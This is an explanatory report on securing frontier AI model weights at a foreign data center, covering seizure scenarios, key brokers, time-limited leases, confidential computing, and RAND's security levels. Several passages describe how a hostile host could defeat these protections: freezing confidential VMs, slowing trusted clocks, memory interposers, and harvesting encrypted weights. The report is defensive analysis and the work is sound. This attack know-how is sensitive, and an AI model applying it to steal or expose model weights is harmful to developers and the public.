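Suppose a campus uses the same servers for four years. The developer sends a new model every six months, eight in all, and each is worth stealing for a year after it arrives. The developer stops giving the servers keys once they are retired. The table assumes these servers take as long to break as the consoles did.

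| Break comes after | Precedent | Models safe for their full year | Models exposed partway through | Models exposed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | First Xbox | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 13 months | Nintendo Switch | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 49 months | PlayStation 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 148 months | Xbox One | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Protection that lasted only as long as the Switch's would cover the first model but not most of the others. Four years of protection would be enough, although Sony's console, which lasted about that long, is considered a famous failure. The developer can reduce its risk by sending its best models only to recent chips and serving older models on older ones, but outsiders have had less time to find the flaws in a new chip. The calculation also doesn't cover a thief who wants one dangerous capability.

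### What nobody publishes

The table of broken devices can make success look more common than it is, because people who try to open a device and fail rarely publish the result. But it also leaves out successes that states keep secret, so a device may have been broken before its first public attack.

A few reports point to attacks that nobody announced. When Temkin's work on the Switch became public, Cyber Defense Magazine wrote that others probably already had the exploit. Anderson and Kuhn heard from a source they trusted that an American chip maker had reverse-engineered the Clipper chip, which protected a classified US government cipher, soon after the chip's launch. They also understood that well-funded laboratories routinely recovered keys from chips of known layout by reading voltages with a laser. A senior official at a military agency who read a draft of their paper confirmed to them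 that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that designers can at most impose "cost and delay".

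## What happens to the weights if the host seizes the site?

The developer can stop a seized site from starting the model again, because the key broker can immediately refuse all new requests. The developer can also design the serving software so that running servers stop answering within a set time. But it can't retrieve the encrypted weights from the host's disks, and it can't make a GPU erase its memory if the host blocks the command.

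### Destruction, evacuation and seizure

In early March 2026, drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

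A second group of AWS facilities in Bahrain failed in April, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites there again, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that cloud companies use several sites so that one can cover for another, but that these strikes damaged several at once.

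If the site were destroyed, the developer of the 1 TB model would lose less than AWS's customers did, because it has another copy of the weights at home. Losing power also clears the memory that holds the weights in plaintext. But disks and processors can survive a fire, and a surviving processor still contains its attestation key. The developer should therefore remove every chip at a destroyed site from its approved list, in case somebody salvages one.

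In an evacuation, the developer leaves while the site still works. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS asked its customers to move their work elsewhere and that most managed to. Moving a model is easier than moving a bank's records, since the developer only has to start the same model on other servers. The developer then shuts down the CVMs at the old site and asks the host to delete the encrypted file, but it can't check that the host has deleted every copy.

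In a seizure, someone takes control of working servers to get what is on them. This could be an invading army, the host's government, or the host itself after a broken contract. The 2026 attacks came from the air, and AWS reported damage rather than a takeover. They show a company can lose control of a Gulf site within a day, but they give little evidence of how a thief would behave afterward.

| | Destruction | Evacuation | Seizure |
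|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | Lost with the power | The developer's software erases them | Remain while the servers run |
| Encrypted file on the disks | May survive | The host says it has deleted it | The new owner keeps it |
| Chips and their attestation keys | Some may survive | Stay with the host | The new owner has them |

From abroad, a seizure and a military strike can look the same at first, because in either case servers stop contacting the broker. Official accounts may not settle which one happened. The German broadcaster DW reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had found evidence suggesting that UAE authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. A hostile host could also falsely report that a strike had destroyed some servers, then move them to a laboratory. Satellite images would show a damaged roof, but not who was in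 the server hall.

Iran has declared the campus in the running example a target. In April, its armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE, the campus's first 1-gigawatt phase, and showed a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times reported that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Besides spreading later phases across the country, officials were considering putting some data centers underground and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. They also planned interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

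These measures protect the servers from Iran but not from the host, which would also control the defenses. Spreading the servers out makes it less likely that one strike ends the service, but it puts an encrypted copy of the weights at every site that serves the model. Satellites can't observe servers housed inside a mountain.

### What a refusal can stop

| What the host has | Can the developer stop its use? |
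|---|---|
| A server that is off, or that restarts | Yes, at once |
| A running server that answers prompts | Yes, after a delay that the developer chose in advance |
| A running server that the host has frozen | It can't answer prompts, but the developer can't erase it |
| The encrypted file | No, but the developer can destroy its own copy of the key |
| Weights that the host has already decrypted | No |

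The first answer depends on the broker being out of the host's reach. If the developer had put the broker on the campus, as NVIDIA's reference design does for deployments on customers' own premises, the host would seize it too.

The broker should refuse requests based on which chip sends them, because the host could easily get around a block on the campus's network addresses by sending requests through another country. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise withdrawing decryption access from any TEE that goes out of service. The developer can do this for a seized site by deleting the site's chips and image measurements from its policy.

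### Permission that runs out

A running server no longer needs the broker, because it already has the weights. The developer could send it an order to shut down, but the host could block the order because it would travel over the host's network. The software therefore has to shut down on its own when messages from the developer stop arriving.

A lease works this way. It is a permission to keep the weights for a limited time, which the broker must renew. People sometimes call this a time-limited key, but an AES key works forever, so the limit is a rule in the serving program. One renewal goes as follows:

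1. The program reads its clock, which gives c₀, and sends the broker a fresh attestation report.
2. The broker checks the report against its current policy and returns a signed lease of length L.
3. The program sets its deadline to c₀ + L.
4. Before computing each new token, the program compares the clock with the deadline. If the deadline has passed, it stops answering, overwrites the weights and shuts down.

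The program counts the lease from the moment it sends its request, so a host that delays the reply only shortens the lease. The program should also erase the weight key as soon as it has loaded the weights. It doesn't need the key again until the next start, and a server seized after that would contain no key that decrypts the weight file on its disks.

### What the host can do to the deadline

Blocking the network doesn't help the host, because the lease runs out and the service stops. Cutting the power doesn't help either, because the weights in memory are lost.

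Scheduling is a bigger problem for the developer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a virtual machine on an AMD processor runs only after the hypervisor executes an instruction called VMRUN, and control returns to the hypervisor whenever something interrupts the machine, such as a signal from a device. Nothing forces the hypervisor to execute VMRUN again, so the host can freeze the CVM just before the deadline. The frozen program can't check the time or erase the weights, which stay in GPU memory as long as the power is on.

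The host could also freeze only part of the CVM. The hypervisor runs each of the CVM's virtual processors separately, so if one checked the deadline while the others served the model, the host could stop that one and keep the others running. Putting the check in the code that produces each token avoids this. Reading the clock takes a tiny fraction of the several milliseconds needed to produce a token.

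Even a CVM that runs normally can't guarantee that the GPUs are erased. If a host can drop commands to the GPU, as Gu and colleagues suspected on the H100, it could let the program run its shutdown while discarding the wipe commands.

Leases limit how long the host can use the model, but they don't limit how long a prepared host has to attack the hardware, because it can freeze the CVM. A frozen CVM writes nothing to memory, though, so an interposer that looks for repeated ciphertext has nothing new to record. The host would have to read the weights out of the GPU's sealed package, which nobody has publicly done. It would also have to keep the server powered until it found a method, and a single power failure would end the attempt. The extra backup power planned for the UAE's sites would make such a failure less likely.

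### Which clock can the program trust?

The program only has to measure how much time has passed since its last request, not know the date. Most processors have a time stamp counter, a register that goes up at a fixed rate. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can shift or rescale the value the program reads, as *TriHaRd* (2025) explains. A host that made the counter run at half speed would turn a 24-hour lease into a 48-hour one.

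Confidential virtual machines (CVMs) have better clocks. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) describes how Intel TDX detects that a hypervisor has shifted the timestamp counter and reports an error when the virtual machine resumes. AMD's SecureTSC feature keeps each virtual machine's counter rising steadily, whatever the hypervisor does to its own. With either protection, a CVM that the host freezes for a week and then resumes will detect at its next check that the deadline has passed, so it can produce at most the token it was working on. The developer's policy should therefore require SecureTSC on AMD servers.

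The program also needs to measure how fast the counter runs. Bettinger and colleagues tested Triad, a system that gives a shared clock to programs in Intel's older SGX environments. Triad measures the counter's speed by having a remote time server reply after waits of different lengths. The messages are encrypted, but the host can guess from their timing which ones request a long wait, and delay only those.

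Suppose the counter advances by 2,900 million per second, as it did on their test machine. The program asks for one reply at once and another after one second, and the host holds back the second reply for an extra half second. The program then counts 4,350 million and concludes that this is one second. It will measure every real second as two-thirds of a second, so a 24-hour lease will last

24 × 4,350 ÷ 2,900 = 36 hours.

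A CVM that measured its counter over the host's network would have the same weakness, so it should get the speed from the processor.

Triad also has computers take the time from one another, and they all end up following the fastest clock, so a single compromised machine could push the others' clocks arbitrarily far ahead. In a lease system, this would make every server erase its weights at once. The host can already stop the servers on its campus, but it should not be able to stop the developer's servers in other countries, so the two groups should not share a clock.

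Another possible clock is the Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip in many servers. Its owner can set it to run up to 32.5% too fast or too slow, and at the slow end a 24-hour lease would last about 35.6 hours. Ordinary inaccuracy matters much less, since Triad's clocks drifted by about 110 parts per million, or 9.5 seconds a day, when not under attack.

### Short leases and cable faults

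A program that renews its L-hour lease every r hours has at least L − r hours left when the network fails, so it can survive any fault shorter than that. After the broker starts refusing renewals, the host can use the model for at most L hours. A shorter lease lowers this limit, but the program then survives only shorter faults. The last column shows the worst case for a six-hour cable fault, excluding restart time.

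| Lease (L) | Renewal every (r) | Longest use after a refusal | Faults it always survives | Outage from a six-hour fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Up to 8 minutes | 5 hours 52 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Up to 50 minutes | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | Up to 23 hours | None |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | Up to 6 days | None |

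Restarting adds to the outage. Loading the weights takes well under a minute at the speeds measured on B200s, but every server must pass attestation again, and under the example policy an employee of the developer must approve each start.

Some designs add a grace period after a lease expires. In Sirraya Labs' *Lease Cap*, a specification from a small project, the holder keeps its permission for a short time but has to contact the issuer before it gets access again. This is useful when both sides are honest. But the host can cause a network fault on the campus whenever it likes, so if the weights stay in memory during the grace period, the effect is the same as a longer lease.

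Because a prepared host can freeze the servers anyway, a lease of a few minutes would add little protection and cause many outages. A lease of several hours seems more sensible in normal times. The broker sets the length at each renewal, so the developer can change it as the danger changes. For example, the developer could use 24-hour leases in peacetime and one-hour leases after a ceasefire collapses, and each server would switch to the shorter lease at its next renewal. But war also damages cables and power lines, so the short leases would apply when faults are most frequent. Hospitals and ministries that use the model would then lose it during an emergency, so the developer has a strong reason to keep a smaller, less valuable model ready for them.

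### Encrypted copies outlast the site

The host can copy the encrypted weights on the day they arrive, before any seizure, and the developer will not notice. Streaming the weights from abroad at every start would not prevent this, since the host could record the stream. The developer should assume that the host has a permanent copy of the encrypted weights.

A host that seizes the site can keep the encrypted weights and try to decrypt them later, a danger that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". The host is more likely to succeed through a leaked key than by breaking the cipher, because even a large quantum computer would need around 2¹²⁸ steps to search for an AES-256 key. But the host can also record the message in which the broker sends the weight key. If that message is protected by an elliptic-curve key, as it is in many such systems, a large quantum computer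 could decrypt it. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the message with a method that resists quantum computers, such as ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024. The developer has to do so before the broker first sends the key, because it can't change a message that the host has already recorded.

Changing the weight key later doesn't protect copies encrypted under the old key. Suppose the developer sends the campus an encrypted copy of the weights. A year later, it suspects that the key is no longer safe, so it sends the same weights encrypted under a new key and asks the host to delete the first copy. The host keeps both. If the old key leaks, the host can use it to decrypt the first copy and get the weights.

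Many key services encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second. Replacing the second key is quick because the service only has to re-encrypt 32 bytes. However, the key that decrypts the weights stays the same, so this helps even less than replacing K₁ does.

Giving each site its own weight key helps. A host in Abu Dhabi, for example, would have a file that only the Abu Dhabi key opens, so a key leaked from a site in another country would not decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn against protecting too many copies of a model with one key.

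After a seizure, the developer can also destroy the site's key, including every backup. If it only refuses requests, the key stays in the broker, where a hacker or a dishonest employee could still find it years later. Destroying the key removes that risk, and the developer loses almost nothing because it can encrypt its own copy of the weights under a new key for another site. The host could then use only a key that somebody had already taken or one it later recovered from its recordings.

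### A seizure hour by hour

Suppose the campus's servers have 24-hour leases that they renew every hour, the campus has its own weight key, and the developer learns of the seizure two hours after it begins.

| Time since the seizure | What happens | What the host has |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Security forces enter the site and send the staff home | Running servers, which still renew their leases |
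| 0:13 | The host finishes copying the encrypted file to another location | Ciphertext that the developer can never delete |
| 2:00 | The developer finds out, refuses all requests and destroys the site's key | Running servers that can no longer renew |
| 25:00 to 26:00 | The leases run out, and the servers stop answering | Nothing readable, if the servers erase themselves |
| Any time before 26:00 | Alternatively, the host freezes some servers and keeps them powered | Weights in GPU memory, with no deadline |

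The copy of the encrypted weights at 0:13 takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, and copying the decrypted weights would take just as long. If the host had the weight key, decrypting the file would take about another 100 seconds, for a total of about 15 minutes.

In general, the host can use the model for at most the time the developer takes to notice the seizure plus the length of one lease. With two hours to notice and a 24-hour lease, that is 26 hours. One-hour leases would cut this to three hours, and faster detection would then help more than even shorter leases.

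The first two hours after a seizure are the most dangerous, because the broker still releases keys. The host could restart a server with an interposer fitted, and a war would make the server's request for its key seem plausible. If the host captured the key half an hour after the seizure, the weights could be in another country 15 minutes later, more than an hour before the developer found out. Refusing to release more keys or letting leases expire would then not protect the weights. A developer that hears of an attack near the site should therefore stop approving restarts before investigating, even though some requests will be legitimate.

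A government could also avoid the timeline by ordering the operator to cooperate and keep quiet. The servers would keep renewing, their reports would stay correct, and the broker would have no reason to refuse them. The US government might not notice. Just Security argues that a US rule published in July, which lifted export restrictions on AI chips for the UAE, reduced the US government's visibility into weights in the Gulf and its legal authority over them.

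The developer would have to look for indirect signs, such as unusually frequent restarts or a server that misses its renewals for a week and then returns. The broker should refuse that server until someone the developer trusts has inspected it, because the host may have moved it to a laboratory during that week.

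## What could make physical possession less useful to a hostile host?

A developer could make physical possession less useful to a hostile host by having its own guards watch the racks, sending the campus less valuable models, and one day buying processors whose memory encryption defeats interposers. Certificates that name a server's manager or location help only if someone other than the host signs them. Shuffling the weights inside GPU memory would slow a host with a laboratory but probably not stop it.

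| Addition | Administrator | Technician | Owner with a laboratory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate naming the manager or site | One design reveals a modified hypervisor | No effect | Useful only if an independent custodian signs | Under a second per check, plus the custodian |
| Sealed racks, cameras, the developer's guards | No effect | Stops or detects | Detects, until the state removes the guards | Staff and slower repairs |
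| Memory encryption that detects old data | Catches some software attacks too | Stops interposers | Stops interposers, not attacks on the chip | New processors, memory, speed |
| Shuffled weights in GPU memory | No effect | Slows | Slows | Slower loading |
| A weaker model, or part of one | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Worse or slower answers |

### Certificates that name the manager

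An attestation report doesn't show a cloud customer whether its CVM runs in the data center of a company it trusts. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, says that anyone relying on a TEE has to include the hosting provider in the trust model, but that it is surprisingly hard to be sure who the provider is. The usual way to identify the provider is a certificate from the company that manages the machine.

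AMD offers cloud companies a signing key whose certificate contains the company's ID, so a verifier can refuse every other company's machines. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes the key as unique to a cloud company and a firmware version, whereas the usual key belongs to one chip. Sakurai explains that the company requests the key for a particular machine, and the firmware then signs with it instead of the chip's own key.

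On a foreign campus, the developer should insist that servers sign attestation reports with the chip's own key instead of a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). The developer can match the chip's own key against its list of delivered chips, but a VLEK certificate has no field for the chip. AMD defines the VLEK so that all of a company's servers of the same generation share it if they run the same firmware. A host that extracted the key from one server could therefore sign reports that appear to come from the company's matching servers in any other country.

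Intel's version avoids the shared key. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), written by Intel engineers, defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The statement identifies the platform by a number that also appears in its attestation evidence. The verifier checks that the two numbers match and passes the owner's name to the developer's policy. The signer is the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, not Intel, so a statement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it.

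The draft provides no way to withdraw a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a custodian endorsed a campus server in June 2026 and the host expelled the custodian a year later, the endorsement would stay valid until June 2031. Bronk and colleagues advise short validity periods. On the campus, a custodian could sign a new endorsement every day, or revoke its signing certificate, which would cancel every endorsement under it.

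Sakurai's TEE Anchor, released in September 2026, works with AMD, Intel and Arm processors. The organization that manages a server reads the processor's unique chip ID from manufacturer-signed data and puts it in its own certificate. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the attested chip ID with the one in the organization's certificate. An attacker with an attestation key stolen from another server fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The organization can also revoke a machine without waiting for AMD or Intel to act.

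The extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds to ordinary verification for Intel TDX, a 36% increase, and about 5.5 milliseconds for SGX. Both delays are negligible for a developer that checks a server at each start and renewal.

TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and it makes the organization responsible for guarding them. This is a problem on the campus because that organization is the host, the party the developer wants to keep out. The host's certificates would be accurate, but they would prove only that the host has the servers, which the developer already knows from its own list of chips. The certificates would add something only if a custodian other than the host signed them and knew who had been near the servers since it last signed.

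### Evidence of where a machine is

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), by Rezabek and colleagues, ties a CVM to a particular building's hardware. It uses the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which the cloud company certifies as being in its data center. A release would go like this:

1. As the server starts, it records measurements of its firmware and hypervisor in the TPM.
2. The server creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved state, and the TPM signs a statement confirming the key.
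3. The CVM puts a hash of that key into its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks both reports, the hash, and the cloud company's certificate for the TPM.

An attacker cannot pass attestation by running the CVM at home and forwarding the TPM's part of the check to a real data center, because the hash in the CVM's report belongs to a different key. The measurements alone would not reveal this attack, since two servers with the same software produce the same values.

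Unlike a certificate of ownership, DCEA also reveals a modified hypervisor. This helps against a hostile administrator, because several published attacks use a malicious hypervisor to infer what a CVM is doing. Sakurai quotes delays of about 550 milliseconds for each signed report from a physical TPM and 300 milliseconds from a virtual one, which is slow but tolerable once per start. The processor is a bigger obstacle. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Intel TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that record what a CVM loads after launch, so the servers in the example policy could not use DCEA.

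DCEA relies on the assumption that the cloud company won't tamper with its own servers because doing so would damage its reputation. Reputational damage is a weak deterrent for a state that wants only one file, such as a model's weights.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what the developer needs. Its members are independent organizations that keep a shared, signed registry linking chip IDs to physical locations. According to Sakurai, members have to witness a machine in person, attach radio tags that show tampering, and approve each entry by majority vote. Sakurai counts this procedure as a drawback, and it is one for a fleet of ordinary cloud servers. On the campus, the visit is the valuable part because someone other than the host sees the machine. But the witness can't know what happens to the server after leaving.

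Measuring distance over the network cannot replace a witness. A network address does not prove a machine's location because a proxy can disguise it, as the expired IETF draft *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* explains. Response time is better evidence. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a trusted computer in Abu Dhabi gets a signed reply within one millisecond, the signer is at most 100 kilometers away. But replying from a laboratory 10 kilometers from the campus would add only 0.1 milliseconds, and Rezabek and colleagues note that network noise already blurs such measurements.

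### Sealed racks and the developer's own guards

A custodian can honestly endorse the servers only if it would notice someone opening them. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a certifying authority could cover machines outside the cloud by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. They don't specify a design, but the key broker makes a fairly simple one possible.

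The custodian would surround each rack with a conducting mesh, like the one in the IBM 4758, and install a small battery-powered controller with its own signing key. At every key release and renewal, the broker would require the usual reports and the controller's signature on a fresh nonce. If someone cut the mesh, the controller would switch off the rack and erase its own key. The power loss would clear the weights from memory, and the broker would refuse the rack from then on because the controller could no longer sign. The controller needs its own key because a processor's attestation key derives from a secret fixed in the chip, which the controller cannot erase.

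A rack is much harder to seal than a bank's security card because power lines, network cables and cooling pipes have to pass through the mesh, and each opening is a possible way in. Repairs are the larger problem, since letting the host's technicians do them unsupervised would make the seal pointless. The custodian would have to attend each time a server was opened, then inspect the rack, reseal it and give the controller a new key. If a campus had 1,000 servers and each needed opening once a year, that would mean almost three openings a day. A false alarm would also shut down a working service.

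The seal has to be in place before the host receives the servers. Sakurai, like Rezabek and colleagues, assumes that nobody has tampered with a machine before it arrives, and BadRAM needed access to a memory module only once. On the campus, the developer would have to buy the servers itself, inspect them, and guard them in transit.

Cameras cost less, but the host supplies their power and network connection and can put a screen in front of the lens. Signing each picture together with a fresh nonce would stop the host from replaying old footage over the network. The broker could treat missing pictures as an alarm. The host could then interrupt the service by blocking the pictures, but this would give it no new way to get the weights.

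Guards who answer to the developer would notice more than cameras, but they cost more. Keeping one guard on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. Each post needs about ten people to cover holidays and keep two guards on every shift, so that bribing one wouldn't be enough. If the UAE spreads its data centers across the country, the developer needs guards at every site that holds the model.

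Such guards would put the owner in roughly the position of the technician, but they can't resist a state that decides to remove them. In that case, they mainly serve as an alarm. In the seizure example, one-hour leases let the host use the model for up to three hours. If the guards reported every ten minutes and the broker treated a missed report as a seizure, that limit would fall to about 70 minutes, and the host would have much less time to fit an interposer and request the key again.

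### Memory that detects old data

Server processors encrypt their memory, but neither AMD nor Intel guarantees freshness, meaning that the data a processor reads back are the latest it wrote. For example, a serving program might store a 1 in memory while it has permission to run and overwrite it with a 0 when the permission ends. An interposer could record the encrypted 1 and its integrity tag, then put both back later. The processor would accept the 1 because the tag is genuine. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes the same weakness in the memory of AI accelerators.

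A counter fixes this. Suppose the processor numbers its writes to each address and includes that number in both the encryption and the tag. If it wrote the 1 as its seventh write and the 0 as its eighth, it expects a tag made with the number 8 when it reads the address, so the old data fail the check. Counters would also have defeated the dictionaries behind WireTap and TEE.fail, but the counters themselves need a Merkle tree to protect them.

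Intel's early SGX for personal computers worked this way. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, by Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025, first published by Intel in 2021), explains what SGX was used for and why Intel dropped the tree from the server version. The early uses included password vaults, fingerprint matching and copy protection for films. These needed little memory, and with copy protection the likely attacker is the computer's owner, as on the campus.

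On servers, customers began putting whole applications into SGX, so the protected memory had to grow and the processor had to read more levels of the tree. The tree also takes up storage. If every 64-byte line needs an 8-byte counter, the counters for 1 TB take 125 GB, and the higher levels bring the total to about 143 GB, not counting any integrity tags.

The tree had also caught changes that software made through a second address for the same memory. Johnson and colleagues describe replacing it with a marker bit for each line, which catches ordinary software writing into SGX memory, and a startup check for duplicate addresses inside the SGX region. They wrote that no hardware could detect those duplicates while the server was running, a gap that Battering RAM later exploited.

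The same design does protect the link between two processors in one server against eavesdropping, tampering and replay. Preventing replay on a link takes only a running count at each end, while preventing it in memory takes a count for every line.

A developer hosting weights abroad needs freshness protection for only a small part of a server's memory, because the interposer attacks on the campus would target keys, which take up a few kilobytes. A processor could offer a small region with counters and a tree, perhaps the 512 MB that Intel's older design covered, beside a large region with ordinary encryption. The small region could hold the weight key, the CVM's single-use private key and Intel's attestation enclave, and its counters and tree would take only about 73 MB. The signing and decryption code would have to run entirely within that region and keep its temporary values there.

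Such memory would stop an interposer, whether a technician or the owner installed it. It would not stop an attacker from glitching the Secure Processor's voltage, reading a root secret from the chip's fuses, or probing inside the GPU's package. It would also require a new generation of processors, because the memory controller has to change. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for this, partly because Intel discontinued the older design because it was too slow.

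### Shuffling the weights in GPU memory

The weights are stored unencrypted in the H100's HBM, and probably in the B200's. An owner that managed to read the memory chips could usually work out easily which bytes belong to which part of the model, because serving software puts each layer in one long, continuous stretch of memory, in order.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), released in June 2026 by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes software that breaks up that order. The software loads the layers in random order, scatters each layer across physical memory in pages of 2 megabytes (MB), and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. It also floods the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which slows anyone copying GPU memory over the same link. The GPU's own address translation still finds every page, so the model gives the same answers.

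Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models of 8 to 30 billion weights. In their attack, they copied a GPU's memory and tried different orders of the contiguous pieces until the reassembled model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model but could not rebuild even 64 MB of one protected by CloakLM. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

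The protection has little effect on speed once the model is running. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and doing one every 1,500 steps caused no visible slowdown. Flooding the link slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per GB. If that rate held for the running example, with each B200 loading 125 GB in parallel, a start would take a little over two minutes longer. The flooding also raised the time to copy 48 GB out of a GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, but a delay of minutes would not stop a host that can wait.

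The second test is weaker evidence. Jain and colleagues simulated the PCIe tap because they lacked the hardware for a real one, and the model they rebuilt was a small image classifier. Shuffling reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing for a yes-or-no classifier. Confidential mode already encrypts PCIe traffic, so only the scattered pages would add much protection on the campus.

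Jain and colleagues assume an attacker very different from a hostile host. They trust the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, and they exclude attackers who can read the table that maps the program's addresses to physical pages. They also concede that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover data at some level. They aim to make rebuilding the model cost more than training one.

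Running CloakLM inside a CVM would protect it from the host's software, although the published tests used GPUs without confidential mode. However, a GPU generally keeps the table in its own memory, so an owner that copied all of the HBM would probably copy the table too.

Even without the table, an attacker could do better than trying every order. A B200's share of the 1 TB model fills about 62,500 pages. Each page holds a piece of a large matrix, and neighboring pieces have similar statistics, so an attacker could use those similarities to work out which pages belong together. If the developer had published an earlier relative of the model, the attacker could also compare pages with that. Nobody has published such an attack on CloakLM, but a state would need only one that works. Shuffling adds little enough overhead to be worth using, but a developer shouldn't send the campus a more valuable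 model because of it.

### Sending the campus less

The remaining option is to reduce the value of what a host could steal. This works against every kind of host, including one with an unpublished attack, because it doesn't depend on the hardware.

The simplest way is to host an older or smaller model. An old model is of little use to a rival, but it may still have a dangerous capability that another thief wants. To guard against that, the developer would have to leave the relevant material out of the training data, or test the model with its refusals removed and not host it abroad if it showed the capability.

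Another way is to split a strong model. The campus could compute the first nine-tenths of the layers and send the intermediate result to the developer's own data center, which would compute the rest and send back the next token. The host would then never have the complete weights.

The network makes this slow, because a model produces its answer one token at a time, and every token needs a round trip. Let N be the number of tokens, t the computing time per token, d the length of the cable, v the speed of light in fiber and k the number of tokens settled per trip. The answer then takes

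N × t + (N ÷ k) × 2d ÷ v

Normally k is 1. A small model on the campus can raise k by guessing several tokens ahead for the large model to check together. The table assumes 1,000 tokens, 7 milliseconds of computing per token and a signal speed of 200,000 kilometers per second. It leaves out delays in network equipment and the computing needed for the guesses.

| Cable length | Split model, k = 1 | Split model, k = 4 | Whole model at home |
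|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 12 seconds | 8.3 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| 5,000 km | 57 seconds | 19.5 seconds | 7.1 seconds |
| 15,000 km | 157 seconds | 44.5 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Serving the whole model from home is faster than splitting it at every distance, because the prompt travels once and the answer streams back. It also keeps all the weights out of the host's reach. A split would make sense only if the campus had computing power that the developer lacked at home.

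The split also protects less than it seems to. The host has nine-tenths of the layers and could train replacements for the rest to predict the next word in ordinary text. This would probably cost far less than training the whole model, though the copy might lose some of the original's skill. If the developer kept only the final matrix at home and returned its full output, the host could solve for the matrix from enough pairs of inputs and outputs. Returning only the chosen token leaks less. Keeping more layers at home makes the copy harder to complete but also moves more of the computing away from the campus.

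A split also sends data derived from customers' prompts out of the country, and someone might be able to reconstruct the prompts from that data. Customers who chose local hosting because of data residency rules would lose their reason for choosing it.

A developer could instead run an older model on the campus and forward only the hardest questions to its newest model at home, so the newest weights would never leave. Each forwarded question would add a round trip of about 0.15 seconds over 15,000 kilometers of cable. The customer would decide which questions may go abroad. A ministry whose data must stay in the country could not forward any, so it would be limited to the best model whose theft the developer could tolerate.

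## Has anyone required confidential computing in Gulf or other foreign deals?

No public document shows that anyone has required confidential computing in a Gulf or other foreign deal. RAND, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all recommended it for model weights in 2024. Since then, American companies have signed deals worth billions of dollars in the Gulf, and the US government has written new export rules for AI chips there. The published rules and disclosed deal terms do not mention confidential computing. Some contracts and licenses remain secret and could contain such a requirement.

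### RAND's levels and requirements

Much of the discussion builds on RAND's 2024 report. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote it. It also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the level below:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
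| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND recommends SL4 or SL5 for frontier models. Confidential computing was one of only two measures on which the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed, as elsiejang1 notes. At SL4, RAND sets three requirements for it:

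1. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
2. A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, must encrypt the weights.
3. The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The code must not output the weights, the key or intermediate values.

Current hardware doesn't meet SL4's physical requirement. RAND noted in 2024 that the H100 lacked the necessary physical protection, and neither AMD nor Intel promises to stop an interposer on the memory of a running server. A developer that claims SL4 for a site it doesn't control would therefore need guards or sealed racks to meet the requirement.

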